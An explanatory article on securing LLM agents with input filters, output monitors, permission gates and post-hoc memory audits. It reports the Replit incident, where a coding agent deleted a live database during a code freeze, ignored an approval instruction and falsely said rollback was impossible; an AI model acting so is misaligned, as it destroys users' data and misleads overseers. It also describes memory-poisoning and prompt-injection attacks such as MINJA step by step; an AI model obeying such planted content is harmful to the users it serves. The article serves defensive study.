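# Combining post-hoc audits with input filters, output monitoring and permission controls in LLM agents

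## What filters, monitors, permissions and post-hoc audits each do

An LLM agent is a large language model (LLM) that runs in a loop and acts through tools. In each turn of the loop, as *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) describes it, the agent observes the state of its environment, reasons about what to do next, and calls a tool, which may search the web, run code, send an email or pay a bill. The result is added to the text that the model reads in the next turn. Much of that text comes from outside sources, including web pages, documents and other programs. Many agents also have persistent memory, which stores records between sessions for use in later tasks. For example, a cooking assistant may remember a user's dietary restrictions.

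Operators can protect LLM agents in two ways. Online safeguards (input filters, output monitors and permission controls) act while the agent is running. Post-hoc audits begin after someone observes harm and aim to find the cause so that it can be removed.

### Three safeguards and an audit

An input filter checks content before the agent reads or stores it. The filter in *SafeHarness* (2026), a security architecture for agents, screens tool outputs and retrieved documents as well as the user's message, and marks what it flags as untrusted so that later checks can be stricter. An output monitor checks what the agent says, plans or does, either before an action runs or some time after. Anthropic uses both in the auto mode of its Claude agent. A probe scans files, web pages and command output before they reach the model, and adds a warning when the text looks like an attempt to hijack the agent.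 A classifier then judges each action before it runs, so a human doesn't have to approve every step. Both components estimate whether something is wrong, and either can be mistaken.

A permission control is a rule that software outside the model enforces to allow, block or escalate each tool call, whatever the model has concluded. *MemLineage* (2026) lists the tools for which this matters most as those that write files, transfer money, send data to outside servers or execute code. *Kairos* (2026) applies the rule at the boundary of the agent's isolated environment, so effects must pass the same checkpoint whether they come from a tool call or a script the agent wrote. This also produces a complete record of the agent's effects for later audits.

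*Backtracking Agent Applications Security Incidents* (Cai, Kim and Liu, 2026) describes how, after an attack, an organisation traces the compromise back to the point of entry, repairs the damage and tries to prevent a recurrence. A successful investigation gives the administrator something to act on, such as the name of the one poisoned file in a knowledge base of several hundred documents. It can also show the developers which extra log entry would have shortened the search.

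### An invoice paid to the wrong account

*MemSecBench* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for the security of agent memory, includes a mundane example. On 30 May, a user asks an agent to review a PDF from a new supplier. An attacker has put a payment instruction into the document, which describes a temporary procedure valid until 30 June. The agent saves the payment details as a supplier preference but leaves out the expiry date. On 13 July, it processes an invoice, retrieves the record and sends the money to an obsolete account.

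The story ends there. Suppose the supplier writes at the end of July to ask for its money, and the company investigates. The sequence then has seven points.

| Point on the timeline | In the example | What can act there |
|---|---|---|
| Content arrives | 30 May: the agent opens the PDF | Input filter on documents |
| A memory is written | 30 May: the agent stores the payment details without the expiry date | Input filter on new records; a permission rule on who may set payment details |
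| The memory is retrieved | 13 July: the record enters the model's context | Input filter on retrieved records |
| An action runs | 13 July: the agent pays the invoice | Output monitor; permission control on payments |
| Harm is noticed | Late July: the supplier complains | Users, bookkeeping, delayed monitoring |
| An audit starts | The company looks for the cause | Post-hoc audit |
| A repair is made | The company corrects the record and chases the money | Deletion or correction of memory; a recall of the payment |

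An input filter that searches for hijack attempts would probably let the PDF through, because the text contains no order to disobey the user and, read on 30 May, describes an ordinary arrangement. A check on the new record has a better chance of catching the problem if it compares the record with its source and detects the missing date, or if it blocks unverified documents from setting payment details. A check of the record alone on 13 July would find no date to verify.

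An output monitor might do no better if it checks only whether the payment fits the user's wishes, since the user wants an invoice paid and the agent is paying it. The monitor needs to check the account number against a source that the agent's memory has not affected. Permission controls handle this case most easily. If a rule requires a human to approve every payment to a new or changed account, nobody has to work out where the account number came from. However, the rule also delays every legitimate change of account, and the reviewer still has to call the supplier instead of asking the agent.

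Chen and colleagues also consider 1 July, when the user could have prevented the later error by asking the agent to remove the stale rule and keep the valid supplier preferences. This would be a repair without an audit, since nothing had yet failed, and it relies on the user remembering that a procedure has expired. The investigators in late July can start from the failure, find the record and delete it. Deleting it protects the August invoice, but no change to the agent's memory can recover the July payment.

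### How memory separates cause from effect

Memory poisoning means getting false or malicious records into an agent's persistent memory. According to Microsoft's (2026) post on guarding AI memory, this appeals to attackers because the attack no longer has to succeed within a single prompt. They can plant something that acts later, in a context where defences are often lower and forensic work is harder.

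Such attacks are hard to detect because the planting looks like a normal memory write, the exploitation looks like a normal memory read, and no single session contains evidence of both (Chu, 2026, *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*). A monitor that examines one session at a time can therefore see at most one of the two steps. Cai and colleagues point to incidents in which the planting happens outside the application, because the attacker edits a knowledge-base document directly, and an investigator can observe only the later exploitation.

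Microsoft (2026) has reported numerous real-world attempts at what it calls AI Recommendation Poisoning, in which a link opens an assistant with a pre-filled prompt that plants a lasting preference for a company's product. *Hidden in Memory* (2026) showed that hostile outside content could make ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini store fabricated memories about a user. An assistant could then retrieve and use such a memory after the content was no longer in view.

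A stored falsehood does not always do damage, however. *MemoryDojo* (2026) tested five memory systems with unoptimised poison. Four of them stored nearly all of it in some form, but only about a quarter of retrievals affected the agent's later behaviour. The fifth, Mem0, stored about 61%, and an even smaller share of its retrievals had an effect. This gives a defender some time, but it also means that a week of good behaviour is weak evidence of a clean memory.

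According to *MemPoison* (2026), a strict check when a record is written to memory can often stop one that is harmful on its face, but it judges each record alone. It misses fragments that are plausible individually but harmful when the agent retrieves them together, as well as records that lie dormant until some ordinary event triggers them. The supplier's payment details are close to this last type, because they were harmless in June but wrong by July. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) adds that existing defences against prompt injection, the hiding of instructions in content that an agent reads, only partly cover memory poisoning. It also finds that the settings that make memory useful on long tasks, which lead the agent to write and retrieve records readily, make the agent easier to attack.

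### MINJA, an attack through ordinary conversation

The audit experiments that matter most for the argument below use a single attack, MINJA, from *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2025). The attacker is an ordinary user who can only send queries and cannot open or edit the memory store. The attack assumes that all users share one memory.

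In the tests on a medical agent, the attacker asks a routine question about patient A and appends a claim that A's data is now saved under patient B. The agent accepts the claim, writes it down as the first step of its reasoning and fetches B's data. The system stores the question together with that reasoning. The attacker then repeats the question, shortening the appended claim a little each time. The agent keeps producing the false step because it now uses the earlier records as worked examples. Eventually the memory holds an innocent-looking question paired with corrupted reasoning. When another user asks about patient A, a similarity search retrieves that record, the agent imitates it, and the user may receive B's prescription.

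Across three agents, Dong and colleagues planted 98.2% of their records on average, and 76.8% of attempts reached the attacker's goal (the attack success rate). These agents ran on GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and their memories began with four records or none, so a busy system with a long history may be harder to poison. On one set of hospital records, the attack success rate did fall from 68.9% to 31.1% as the number of harmless queries rose from 25 to 100, but it stayed above 80% on another hospital dataset and on the shopping agent.

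They also tried an input filter, with GPT-4o as the judge. A prompt written for the medical agent flagged 131 of 135 attack queries on one hospital dataset and none of the 135 for the shopping agent. A general prompt flagged 53 of the shopping attacks, but it also flagged 34 of 50 harmless queries on the hospital dataset. A stronger judge might do better. Dong and colleagues did not test permission controls, but they doubt these would help much, because a MINJA attacker uses the same interface as other users and the attack produces reasoning that looks relevant to the task.

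### The claim that an audit complements the safeguards

*MemAudit* (Tan, Yao and colleagues, 2026) starts from an observed failure, estimates which stored memories contributed to it, and ranks them for removal. Tan and colleagues write that the method "complements, rather than replaces, online safeguards", and they name input filtering, output monitoring and permission control. *TracLLM* (2025) made much the same claim about tracing a wrong answer to the text in a model's context. The reasons Tan and colleagues give for their claim all concern what an audit needs before it can work.

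A post-hoc audit can't start until a failure is noticed. Tan and colleagues define a harmful event as a query, the harmful output that followed, and the memories the agent had retrieved, so the investigation begins with an output already known to be harmful. *TracLLM* lists several ways a wrong answer may be discovered: a user reports it, a fact-checking system or detection-based defence flags it, or a developer finds it while testing. Two of these are automated checks, so an audit will often depend on the same monitoring whose misses it is supposed to catch, and it will miss any harmful action that the monitor missed and nobody reported.

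The auditor also needs a usable record, because the method has to replay or reconstruct the event. Where a system has not logged the retrieved memories, Tan and colleagues run the retrieval again, which presumably works less well the more the memory has changed since. Incomplete logs are a common problem. Cai and colleagues describe an incident with GPT-Researcher, an agent that writes research summaries, in which the analyst could use the log to rule out an invented answer and manipulated web pages, leaving a poisoned knowledge base as the suspected cause. But the log did not record individual function calls, so the analyst still had 1,518 places in the source code where the bad content might have entered.

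The last condition is that only a small share of the records be poisoned. Many poisoned records reinforce one another, so the agent keeps misbehaving in the same way after the auditor removes a few. Tan and colleagues call the poisoned share of all records the contamination ratio, and their method broke down once it reached roughly a quarter. For such cases, they suggest stronger prevention or restoring an earlier version of the memory.

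Chu offers a more general argument for layers. If an agent is divided into components, such as memory and tool execution, a defence that reads only what passes through one component cannot improve the odds of detecting an attack that stays entirely within another. This is true but follows almost directly from how Chu sets up the case. The supplier's instruction passes through the PDF reader, the memory and the model's context in turn, and a check at any of these places has some chance of catching it.

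Tan and colleagues argue for combining audits with filters, monitors and permission controls, but their experiments include none of these other safeguards. They attack an agent, audit its memory, remove the suspect records and run the tasks again. Their reasons show that an audit cannot replace the other safeguards, but not how much it adds to good ones, which depends on what those safeguards let through. A filter might keep poisoned records rare enough for the audit to succeed, or it might remove the obvious ones and leave those that an auditor would also find hardest to tell from legitimate records.

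## Deciding which actions must be stopped before they run

In the invoice example, the company can delete the bad record at the end of July, but the money left its account two weeks earlier. An operator has to decide in advance which actions an agent may take freely, leaving any mistakes for later repair, and which need a check before they run. The sorting can happen before the agent goes live, one tool at a time:

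1. List everything that a successful call changes, including who will see the result.
2. For each change, name the step that would undo it and the person or program with the authority to take that step. Then try it on a copy, with someone else's later work in place.
3. Compare the time available for undoing the change with the time it takes to notice the harm and stop the agent.
4. If the undo works and would come in time, compare the cost of checking every call with the expected cost of repairing the few harmful ones.
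5. Put a check in front of any call that has no working undo, any call whose undo would come too late, and any call that nobody has sorted. Do the same, whatever the cost comparison gives, where a single mistake could be catastrophic.

### Five classes of reversibility

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sorts tool calls into five classes according to what it would take to recover from each call. The examples in the last column are from an imaginary accounts office.

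| Class | What recovery takes | Suggested policy | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing, because the call changes no outside state | Act | Reading an invoice |
| R1, restorable | A full record of the earlier state, which the agent can write back on its own authority before any outsider sees the change | Act, then notify | Editing a private spreadsheet after saving a copy |
| R2, compensable | A known further action that reaches an acceptable state at a bounded cost | Ask, or use a pre-approved budget | Booking a courier with a fixed cancellation fee |
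| R3, hard to recover | A human, an outside process or open-ended effort; includes changes to access and credentials | Ask each time | Removing a colleague's access to the ledger |
| R4, irreversible | No recovery exists, as with disclosure or permanent destruction | Never act alone | Emailing customer records to an outsider |

A call with several effects is classed by its worst one. A payment to the wrong account is R3 at best, because the company needs the bank's help to recover the money. A call that the classifier doesn't recognise counts as R4. The agent may take an R4 action only if a human authorises it.

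The arguments of a call matter as well as the tool's name, since one database tool may read a row or delete a table. Waghmare and Sufi first classify a call by the tool's broadest effect and lower the class only for narrowly defined harmless forms. A query does not qualify just because it begins with SELECT, the usual command for reading data, because it can still call functions that change data.

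In *Revisable by Design*, Zhai, Li and Wang (2026) develop a similar scheme for a different problem, in which the user changes the instructions while the agent is working. They classify actions as idempotent, reversible, compensable or irreversible. They take compensation from sagas, a 1987 database technique that pairs each step of a long transaction with another step that offsets it. Their main proposition gives the penalty for an action that turns out to conflict with what the user wants. The penalty is zero if the action changed nothing, and equals the work of running the inverse if the action has an exact one. A compensable action carries a penalty that no algorithm can avoid, and an irreversible action makes it impossible to satisfy the user fully.

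The proof follows directly from the definitions, so the proposition mostly spells out what the classes mean. In practice, it means that a better model cannot lower these costs once the agent has acted. Only different tools can, such as a booking system that accepts cancellations. Zhai and colleagues describe idempotent actions as leaving the world unchanged, but their formula requires only that doing the action twice has the same effect as doing it once. Deleting a file meets that condition even though it changes the world, so operators should sort actions by the description, not the formula.

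The two schemes classify email differently. Zhai and colleagues treat a sent email as compensable because the agent can send a correction. Waghmare and Sufi class any intended delivery to an outsider as R4, even if the sender can delete the message afterwards. A correction can fix a wrong meeting time but can't undo the leak of a customer list. An operator who sorts tools in advance doesn't know what the agent will write, so R4 is the safer default unless another rule limits the recipients or the content.

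Memory writes are easier to undo because storing a record changes only the agent's own state, which a system that keeps earlier versions can restore. The damage comes from later actions that rely on the record. In the supplier example, nothing relied on the bad record for six weeks, and a check on the payment would have exposed the error while deleting the record was still a complete fix. An operator who gates payments strictly can therefore leave more memory writes to a later audit. This conclusion is argued rather than measured. It also fails where the harm is in an answer, as when the MINJA attack leads a medical agent to give a user another patient's prescription, because there is no later tool call to stop.

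### Undo procedures that failed

Waghmare and Sufi tested whether common undo procedures restore what they are supposed to. In one set of tests, an agent edits a file, a person edits it next, and the test program tries to remove the agent's change. Restoring the whole file from a saved copy erased the person's work every time. A three-way merge, which compares the saved copy with the later versions, removed the agent's edit and kept the person's when the two were in separate paragraphs. When both had changed the same line, the merge stopped and left the file unchanged.

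Git, the version-control system that most programmers use, has a documented way to undo a commit (a saved set of changes). It worked for ordinary commits, but when a merge was pending, it lost the markers that record the merge. When a colleague had committed after the agent, the undo removed the colleague's commit from the tip of the branch and left the agent's in place.

Undoing database changes failed less visibly. The agent created a table, someone added a row, and the undo dropped the table along with the row. The database then matched its starting state, so a test that checked only for that would have passed. Another database tool makes each update permanent before it returns, so a later rollback command had nothing to undo. Saving the old values beforehand and writing them back worked, as long as nobody had changed the same row in the meantime.

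Whether closing a browser tab lost unsaved text depended on the browser and the type of text box. In the test, Chromium and Firefox recovered text from a plain text box when the tab was reopened, but Safari did not. None of the three recovered text from a rich text editor, the kind with formatting buttons.

Waghmare and Sufi chose these cases to probe particular claims, and most have only two text variants, so the results show how an undo can fail but not how often. Operators still have reason to test every undo with work done after the original action in place. A guard that refuses to undo an action when something has changed since would have prevented most of the damage, but it would have left the repair to a human.

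The class labels are also uncertain. Waghmare and Sufi compiled a registry of 536 tools with draft labels, 62% of them R0 and 21% R4. Sufi then reviewed a sample that included all 31 tools labelled R1, the class that lets an agent change things without asking. Sufi kept that label for one tool and moved the other 30 to stricter classes, making R1 the least reliable label in the review. The review was not independent, since Sufi is a co-author and mostly approved ratings that an AI had proposed.

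The Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools, lets a tool's maker mark it as read-only or destructive, and an operator might prefer to rely on these marks. When Waghmare and Sufi converted the marks into classes, the classes differed from their registry for 118 of 481 tools. For 20 tools, relying on the marks would have let calls run that require approval under the registry. The registry is itself a draft, so these figures measure disagreement, not error, but the marks cannot show that an action is compensable.

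### What gating by class caught, and how often it asked

To see what a gate based on these classes would do, Waghmare and Sufi examined 2,158 recorded runs of agents built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an older model. The runs came from AgentDojo, a benchmark for prompt injection, and τ²-bench, a benchmark for customer-service agents. For each policy, they counted the calls it would have paused for approval. The attack succeeded in 47 runs, and they could identify the responsible action in 29 of those.

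| Policy | Attack actions it would have paused (of 29) | Approvals requested in 1,209 harmless runs |
|---|---|---|
| Ask only for high-severity actions | 9 | 1,087 |
| Ask for every write | 18 | 1,895 |
| Gate by class, with session tracking | 29 | 1,904 |
| The same gate, treating web visits as ordinary reads | 18 | 1,891 |

The class-based gate covered all 29 attack actions but needed nine more approvals than a simple rule that requires approval for every write. The gain in coverage came from how the gate handles outgoing data. Once the agent has read any data, the gate treats every call that could send data out as irreversible unless the destination is on an approved list. This includes visits to web pages, because a web address can contain a secret that the agent has just read. Without this provision, coverage falls back to 18, as the last row shows.

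Gating by class did not reduce the number of interruptions. Of the 770 harmless runs that had originally succeeded, only 119 would have finished without a request for approval. People who receive that many requests may start approving them by reflex, and the gate will then stop fewer attack actions than it covers. The replay shows that someone would have had the chance to refuse the 29 attack actions, but not whether they would have refused any of them.

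### POLAR and the search for a way back

Before an agent acts, *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) looks for a way to undo the action. For each domain, a person writes down which tool calls undo which others, under what conditions and with what losses. When the agent proposes a call that would change something, the program searches these entries for a sequence of calls that would restore the earlier state. Each step is scored from 0 to 1, with an exact inverse close to 1, a compensating action somewhat lower, and an irreversible effect at 0. The sequence as a whole gets the score of its lowest-scoring step. The program refuses the call if no complete sequence exists or if the score is below 0.80.

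Kang and colleagues tested this on airline, retail and telecom tasks with six models. The average task score rose in 8 of the 18 combinations of model and task type. On airline tasks, four of the weaker models gained between 0.11 and 0.18 points, but the strongest models scored lower than before. On retail tasks, the score of gpt-oss-120B fell from 0.455 to 0.213. The retail action the program blocked most often was the return of a delivered item, which is hard to reverse but which customers legitimately request.

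A further test raises doubts about whether the search helps. Kang and colleagues removed all the entries except exact inverses. The airline domain has none, so the program refused almost every change. The gain was 0.087, compared with 0.080 with the full set of entries, so refusing nearly every change did about as well as searching for a way to undo it. The program also never runs the sequences it finds, so there is no evidence that they would work, and the task score doesn't measure prevented harm.

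POLAR usefully gives auditors a stated reason for each refusal. But the retail results suggest that irreversibility is a good reason to check an action, not to refuse it. For a return, the check must establish whether the customer really wants to send the item back.

### The time available for repair

An undo helps only if someone uses it in time. Every reversible action has an undo window, the period between the action and the moment its effect becomes permanent. Repair can work only if the operator detects the harm and contains it within that window:

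undo window > detection time + containment time

The condition has an older form in time-based security. Winn Schwartau published it in *Time-based security explained* (1998), in the journal *Computers & Security*, a year before the 1999 work of his that Farhang and Grossklags (2017) credit in *When to Invest in Security?*. His formula is P > D + R, which means that a system is secure if its protection holds for longer (P) than it takes to detect an attack (D) and react to it (R). In his example, a jewellery shop's window gives no protection against a hammer, the alarm goes off after one second, and the police arrive two minutes later. The shop is therefore exposed for 121 seconds, and the owner has to ask how much a thief can take in that time.

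Schwartau's formula counts time while the attacker is still trying to get through. With an agent, timing starts after the action has run, and the undo window replaces protection time in the otherwise unchanged inequality. In the supplier example, detection took at least two weeks. If the bank could recall a transfer for only three days, the payment would fail the condition however well the company organised its repair. A message that an outsider reads at once has no undo window, so faster monitoring cannot help. A private file can have a window of months if the company keeps backups that long, although each later edit makes restoration more awkward.

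Harm often goes undetected for a long time in computer security. Farhang and Grossklags found that 150 publicly disclosed breaches up to 2016, before LLM agents existed, took an average of 198 days to discover. An operator who cannot detect harm sooner can sometimes delay the action instead, which leaves more time to stop it. A company could hold outgoing payments until the evening, or keep emails in a queue for ten minutes, but this works only if a person or program checks them before they go out. Zhai and colleagues similarly suggest postponing irreversible steps in a workflow.

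### Weighing the cost of a check against the cost of repair

For actions with a working undo and enough time to use it, the remaining question is whether a check is worth its cost. A simple rule follows from six quantities:

- *p* is the chance that an action is harmful.
- *L* is the loss if a harmful action runs.
- *r* is the share of that loss that the operator can recover later.
- *k* is the cost of the repair.
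- *m* is the gate's miss rate, the share of harmful actions that it lets through.
- *g* is the gate's cost per action, including delay, reviewers' time and the legitimate actions it blocks by mistake.

Without a gate, a harmful action costs the operator the repair plus whatever the repair can't recover, so the expected cost per action is p[(1 − r)L + k]. With a gate, only the share m of harmful actions gets through, which reduces the expected cost to pm[(1 − r)L + k]. But every action, harmful or not, now also costs g. The gate pays for itself when the reduction is greater than g:

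p(1 − m)[(1 − r)L + k] > g

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose that one action in a thousand is harmful (p = 0.001), that repair recovers 90% of the loss (r = 0.9) and costs $200 (k), and that the gate misses 10% of harmful actions (m = 0.1) and costs $0.50 per action (g). If a harmful action loses $10,000, the left side is 0.001 × 0.9 × ($1,000 + $200) = $1.08. This is more than $0.50, so the operator should check first. If it loses $100, the left side is 0.001 × 0.9 × ($10 + $200), or about $0.19, so the operator should let the action run and repair later. In practice, a sensible operator would write off the $100 rather than spend $200 on repair, which makes the check worth even less.

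With these figures, the two options cost the same when the loss is about $3,560. If the action were irreversible, so that the operator recovered nothing and spent nothing on repair, the threshold would fall to about $560. The operator can therefore leave actions with much larger potential losses unchecked if they are reversible, provided the repair works.

The recoverable share r depends on the timing condition. If half of the harmful actions are discovered too late, r falls from 0.9 to 0.45, and checking the $10,000 action becomes worth about $5. The share also depends on the kind of damage. For a poisoned memory, it may drop sharply once about a quarter of the records are bad, which is when the audit by Tan and colleagues stopped working.

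Measurements of m and g exist for some gates. *PARALLAX* (Fokou, 2026) describes an architecture in which the model can only propose actions, and a separate program checks each one before it runs. Fokou fed 280 harmful tool calls directly to the checker, as if an attacker already controlled the model. The default setting missed 3 of them and blocked none of 50 legitimate calls. A stricter setting missed none but blocked 18 of the 50. The checker's fixed rules took less than a millisecond, while its classifier and LLM judge each typically took about two seconds. The miss rates would probably be higher for new attacks, because Fokou had used earlier tests to find and close gaps in the rules. With only 50 legitimate calls, the default setting's lack of false alarms is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 6%.

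False alarms can easily make up most of g. Suppose, again with an invented figure, that each wrongly blocked call costs $5 of someone's time. A gate that blocks 36% of legitimate calls costs about $1.80 per action. If the potential loss is $10,000, the gate saves only $1.20 per action even if it misses nothing. The stricter gate would therefore be the wrong choice for that action, although it catches more attacks.

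The chance of harm, p, is the hardest number to estimate, and an attacker can change it. An attacker who learns that an agent makes small payments without checking them first will try to trigger many of them. The operator can respond by applying the rule to the daily total, so that checks start once the day's unchecked payments add up to more than a set limit.

The rule fails for catastrophic losses. If each action has a one in ten million chance of causing an unrecoverable $1 million loss, a check is worth $0.09 under the rule, so the action runs without one. That may be reasonable for a company that can absorb the loss and average it over many years, but not for one that would go bankrupt the first time. Nobody can reliably measure such small chances, and an estimate that is ten times too low makes the check look ten times less valuable. One poisoned record may also trigger the same harmful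 action hundreds of times before anyone notices, which violates the calculation's assumption that losses are independent.

Other losses have no agreed dollar value. A patient who receives the wrong prescription, or a person whose medical records leak, did not accept the operator's trade-off and gains nothing from the saved reviewing time. The operator should require approval for actions that could cause such losses, or remove the tool, without trying to estimate L in dollars.

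### Snapshots and the Replit deletion

Some designers hope to avoid most of this sorting by saving the state of the system before every risky action. Fokou makes this one of Parallax's four principles and claims that no action within the system's own domain is truly irreversible. Before the agent overwrites or deletes a file, or writes to a database, a component called Chronicle saves a copy of what the action will affect. If the action proves harmful, the operator restores the copy.

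Chronicle can reverse actions only within the system's own domain. Fokou acknowledges that it cannot reverse sent emails, published messages or calls to other companies' services, and recommends human approval for irreversible external actions. These include the supplier payment and most of the leaks that prompt injection attacks are meant to cause.

Snapshots also have limits inside the system. Chronicle saves a copy only before actions it recognises as destructive. Fokou concedes that the checker looks at the command that runs a script but not at the script's contents, so a deletion inside a script might run without a snapshot. Waghmare and Sufi's file tests showed that restoring an old copy erases later work. In their replay of recorded runs, saving copies of files first would have removed only one of the 1,904 approval requests in harmless runs, because those agents mostly did things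 that restoring a file cannot undo.

A rollback can sometimes undo an agent's deletion. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, the founder of a community for software companies, was testing a coding agent from Replit. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent deleted a live database with data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies during a "code and action freeze" that was supposed to prevent any changes. The agent then told Lemkin that a rollback would not work, but he tried one anyway and got the data back, as he wrote in a post that LatestLY reproduced.

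This supports the case for snapshots, since a deletion that looked catastrophic turned out to be recoverable. It also shows why an operator should never ask the agent whether an action is reversible. The agent was wrong about the rollback, and a user who believed it might have given up or waited until the backup expired. Lemkin told Fortune that he would have challenged the agent's account if he had known what he later learned. The reliable way to find out whether data can be recovered is to test the restore before the agent gets access to the live data.

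The rollback worked because the harm stayed inside the database and Lemkin noticed it quickly. If the agent had emailed the 1,200 executives, restoring the database would have left the emails in their inboxes. The freeze evidently didn't stop the agent, which wrote that it had ignored an instruction to wait for human approval. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced better rollback and a planning mode in which the agent cannot touch live code. He also announced an automatic separation between development and production databases, which would keep an agent working on a new feature away from customers' data regardless of the model's reasoning.

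## Setting up input filters and permission controls

After an operator sorts an agent's tools, every call that needs a check also needs a permission control that can block it. Input filters act earlier, on the text that leads the agent to propose the call. They matter most when the harm is in the agent's answer rather than in a tool call.

### Where to filter content

An operator can filter content when it arrives, when a tool returns it, when the agent writes it to memory and when the agent retrieves it. The available information and the consequences of a false alarm differ at each point.

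| Position of the filter | What it can check | What it has no access to | Cost of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| On arrival (messages, uploads) | The whole document and its sender | The later tasks in which the agent will use it | A user cannot use a legitimate document, but notices at once |
| In tool results (web pages, command output) | The text, the tool that returned it and the current task | What the agent will later remember of it | The agent loses information in the middle of a task, or the task stops |
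| When the agent writes a memory | The new record and, if the system kept it, the source | The records that will later appear beside it, and events that will make it false | The agent fails to learn something, and probably nobody notices |
| When the agent retrieves a memory | The record, the current query and the other retrieved records | The record's origin, unless someone stored it | The agent does this task without a good record, which stays in memory |

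An input filter should label the source of content even when it lets the content through, because the sender and the original document are still available at that point. Later checks can use the label.

Filters on tool results have a mixed record. *Progent* (Shi, He et al., 2025) tested three prompt injection detectors on AgentDojo and found high rates of both false alarms and misses. One detector aborted the run whenever it flagged a result, so a false alarm could end the user's task early. Another approach, spotlighting, marks off tool results so that the model can distinguish them from instructions. In *APEX* (2026), spotlighting cut the attack success rate from 17.0% to 0.2% on AgentDojo, but only from 59.8% to 51.1% on Agent Security Bench (ASB), where the attacker also supplies tools. A good score on one benchmark is therefore weak evidence that a filter will work for an agent with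 different tools, and operators should test a filter on their agent's own documents before relying on it.

A filter on memory writes can block every poisoned record and still make the memory useless by rejecting good records too. In one experiment in *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026), the filter rejected all 23 records that the agent tried to store, so no poison got in but the memory stayed empty. An operator should therefore count the good records a filter accepts as well as the bad ones it stops.

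Rewriting records before storing them can remove some attacks without having to detect them. *MEMSAD* (2026) tested an attack that depends on an optimised trigger text. The attack failed completely against Mem0, which uses an LLM to rephrase what it stores, but memory stores that keep the raw text remained fully exposed. But rephrasing can also lose details, such as a supplier's expiry date, so a system that rewrites records should keep the original text for auditors.

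When a memory is checked before being written, the result of that check is also worth storing. *MemGuard* (2026) labels each memory with a confidence score, a verifier's labels and links to conflicting records, then uses this information at retrieval. This improved task success over the strongest competing memory method in all 16 combinations of model and benchmark, and a version that only verified records gained less. The benchmarks measured task performance, not resistance to attack, but the same approach would help with the supplier's record. If the system had stored "unverified supplier PDF, valid until 30 June" beside the payment details, a date check could have rejected them on 13 July.

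### A-MemGuard compares what memories lead to

A check at retrieval can compare records with one another. A-MemGuard, which Wei, Yang and colleagues published in 2025, uses this to look for poisoned records whose text appears harmless. *MemForm* (2026), a benchmark for memory poisoning that adapted the method, describes its main parts. The check runs as follows:

1. The agent retrieves several records for a query.
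2. An LLM writes out the chain of reasoning that each record would lead to.
3. The check compares the chains and flags any record whose chain departs from the consensus.
4. The system stores the flagged reasoning as a lesson in a separate memory and supplies relevant lessons in later tasks.

Suppose the medical agent from the MINJA attack retrieves four records for a question about patient A. Three lead to a search under A's number, and the poisoned one leads to a search under B's. The poisoned record can be caught even if its text looks harmless, because the check only has to detect that its reasoning differs from that of the other three.

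Published results for A-MemGuard vary widely. Chu reports that it stops over 95% of attacks and reduces throughput by about 15%. Chu also says the check runs when the agent writes a record, which doesn't match the other accounts, so these figures need some caution. *MAFIA* (2026) reports that the official code, tested on hospital records, flagged 72–81% of retrieved poison but also 41–48% of retrieved good records. *The Misattribution Gap* (2026) reports a worse result from a very small sample, in which the check caught 7 of 14 poisoned entries and blocked 8 of 10 good ones.

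Part of the gap may come from what each test counted. An attack can fail even if the check misses some of its records, so the rate of stopped attacks can be higher than the rate of flagged poisoned records. If the check discards nearly half the good records, an agent that retrieves four of them will lose about two. That may be tolerable if the agent can look the answer up elsewhere, but not if it depends on its memory.

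The check is also slow because an LLM has to reason about every retrieved record. Liu, Liang and colleagues (2026) report in *Forgetting is Not Always Bad* that their own competing method ran up to 2.13 times faster and used 37.7% fewer tokens.

Consensus helps only when most of the retrieved records are sound. According to *Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own* (2026), A-MemGuard works against attacks that plant few records but fails once the poisoned records form the consensus. It also can't compare records when the agent retrieves only one. *MemForm*'s version skips validation in that case and explicitly does not count the record as safe. The supplier's payment details would probably be the only record retrieved, because nobody else had told the agent how to pay that supplier.

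A record can also disagree with the others because it is the only one that is up to date. If a supplier really changes banks, the first correct record will contradict every older one. So an operator should check a conflicting record against an independent source rather than delete it for disagreeing.

### From a proposed call to a decision

A permission control doesn't have to judge whether a memory is true. It works on the call that the agent proposes:

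1. The agent proposes a call by giving the name of a tool and its arguments. Nothing outside the agent has changed yet.
2. A program between the agent and the tool intercepts the call. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) places this program in a gateway or proxy in front of the tool.
3. The program collects what it needs for a decision: the tool, the arguments, the user's task, the credentials the agent is using and the person who delegated them. It may also check whether the instruction came from the user or from something the agent retrieved.
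4. The program applies the policy and allows the call, blocks it or escalates it to a human.
5. The program records the decision. If it blocked the call, it can also return a reason so that the agent can try another way.

*Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) points out that the location of the program that enforces the policy determines which operations are visible and which effects the system can block. For example, a proxy in front of the payment tool cannot stop a script that contacts the bank directly. The operator can close this gap by giving the bank credentials to the proxy and never to the agent.

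### Progent, AC4A and AgentTrust

A Progent policy is a list of rules, each of which allows or forbids calls to a tool when the arguments meet certain conditions. A rule also determines whether the system responds to a refusal by stopping the agent, asking the user, or returning an error message. Progent doesn't use an LLM to decide whether a call is allowed. It applies the rules that forbid calls before the rules that allow them, and it blocks any call that matches no rule.

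An LLM writes the rules, because nobody could write a policy by hand for every task. It drafts the policy from the user's request before the agent reads any outside content, then proposes changes as the agent learns more. Some tasks require these changes. For example, an agent that has to work through a to-do list in an email can't know which tools it needs until it opens the email.

An attacker may have written part of that email, so Progent compares each proposed policy with the current one, using a solver that can prove statements about logical rules. If the new policy allows nothing that the current one blocks, it takes effect at once. Any other change needs approval, but only 6% of changes in the AgentDojo tests did.

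With GPT-4o as the agent, 39.9% of the AgentDojo attacks succeeded without Progent and 1.0% with it. On ASB, Progent lowered the attack success rate from 70.3% to 3.9%. In these tests, Shi and colleagues approved every expansion automatically to imitate a careless user. On AgentDojo, the rate was 2.5% with the initial policy alone and zero with careful human review of every policy. Most of the remaining failures on ASB involved malicious tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate ones. Shi and colleagues think a human would also struggle to tell these apart without knowing in advance which tools to trust.

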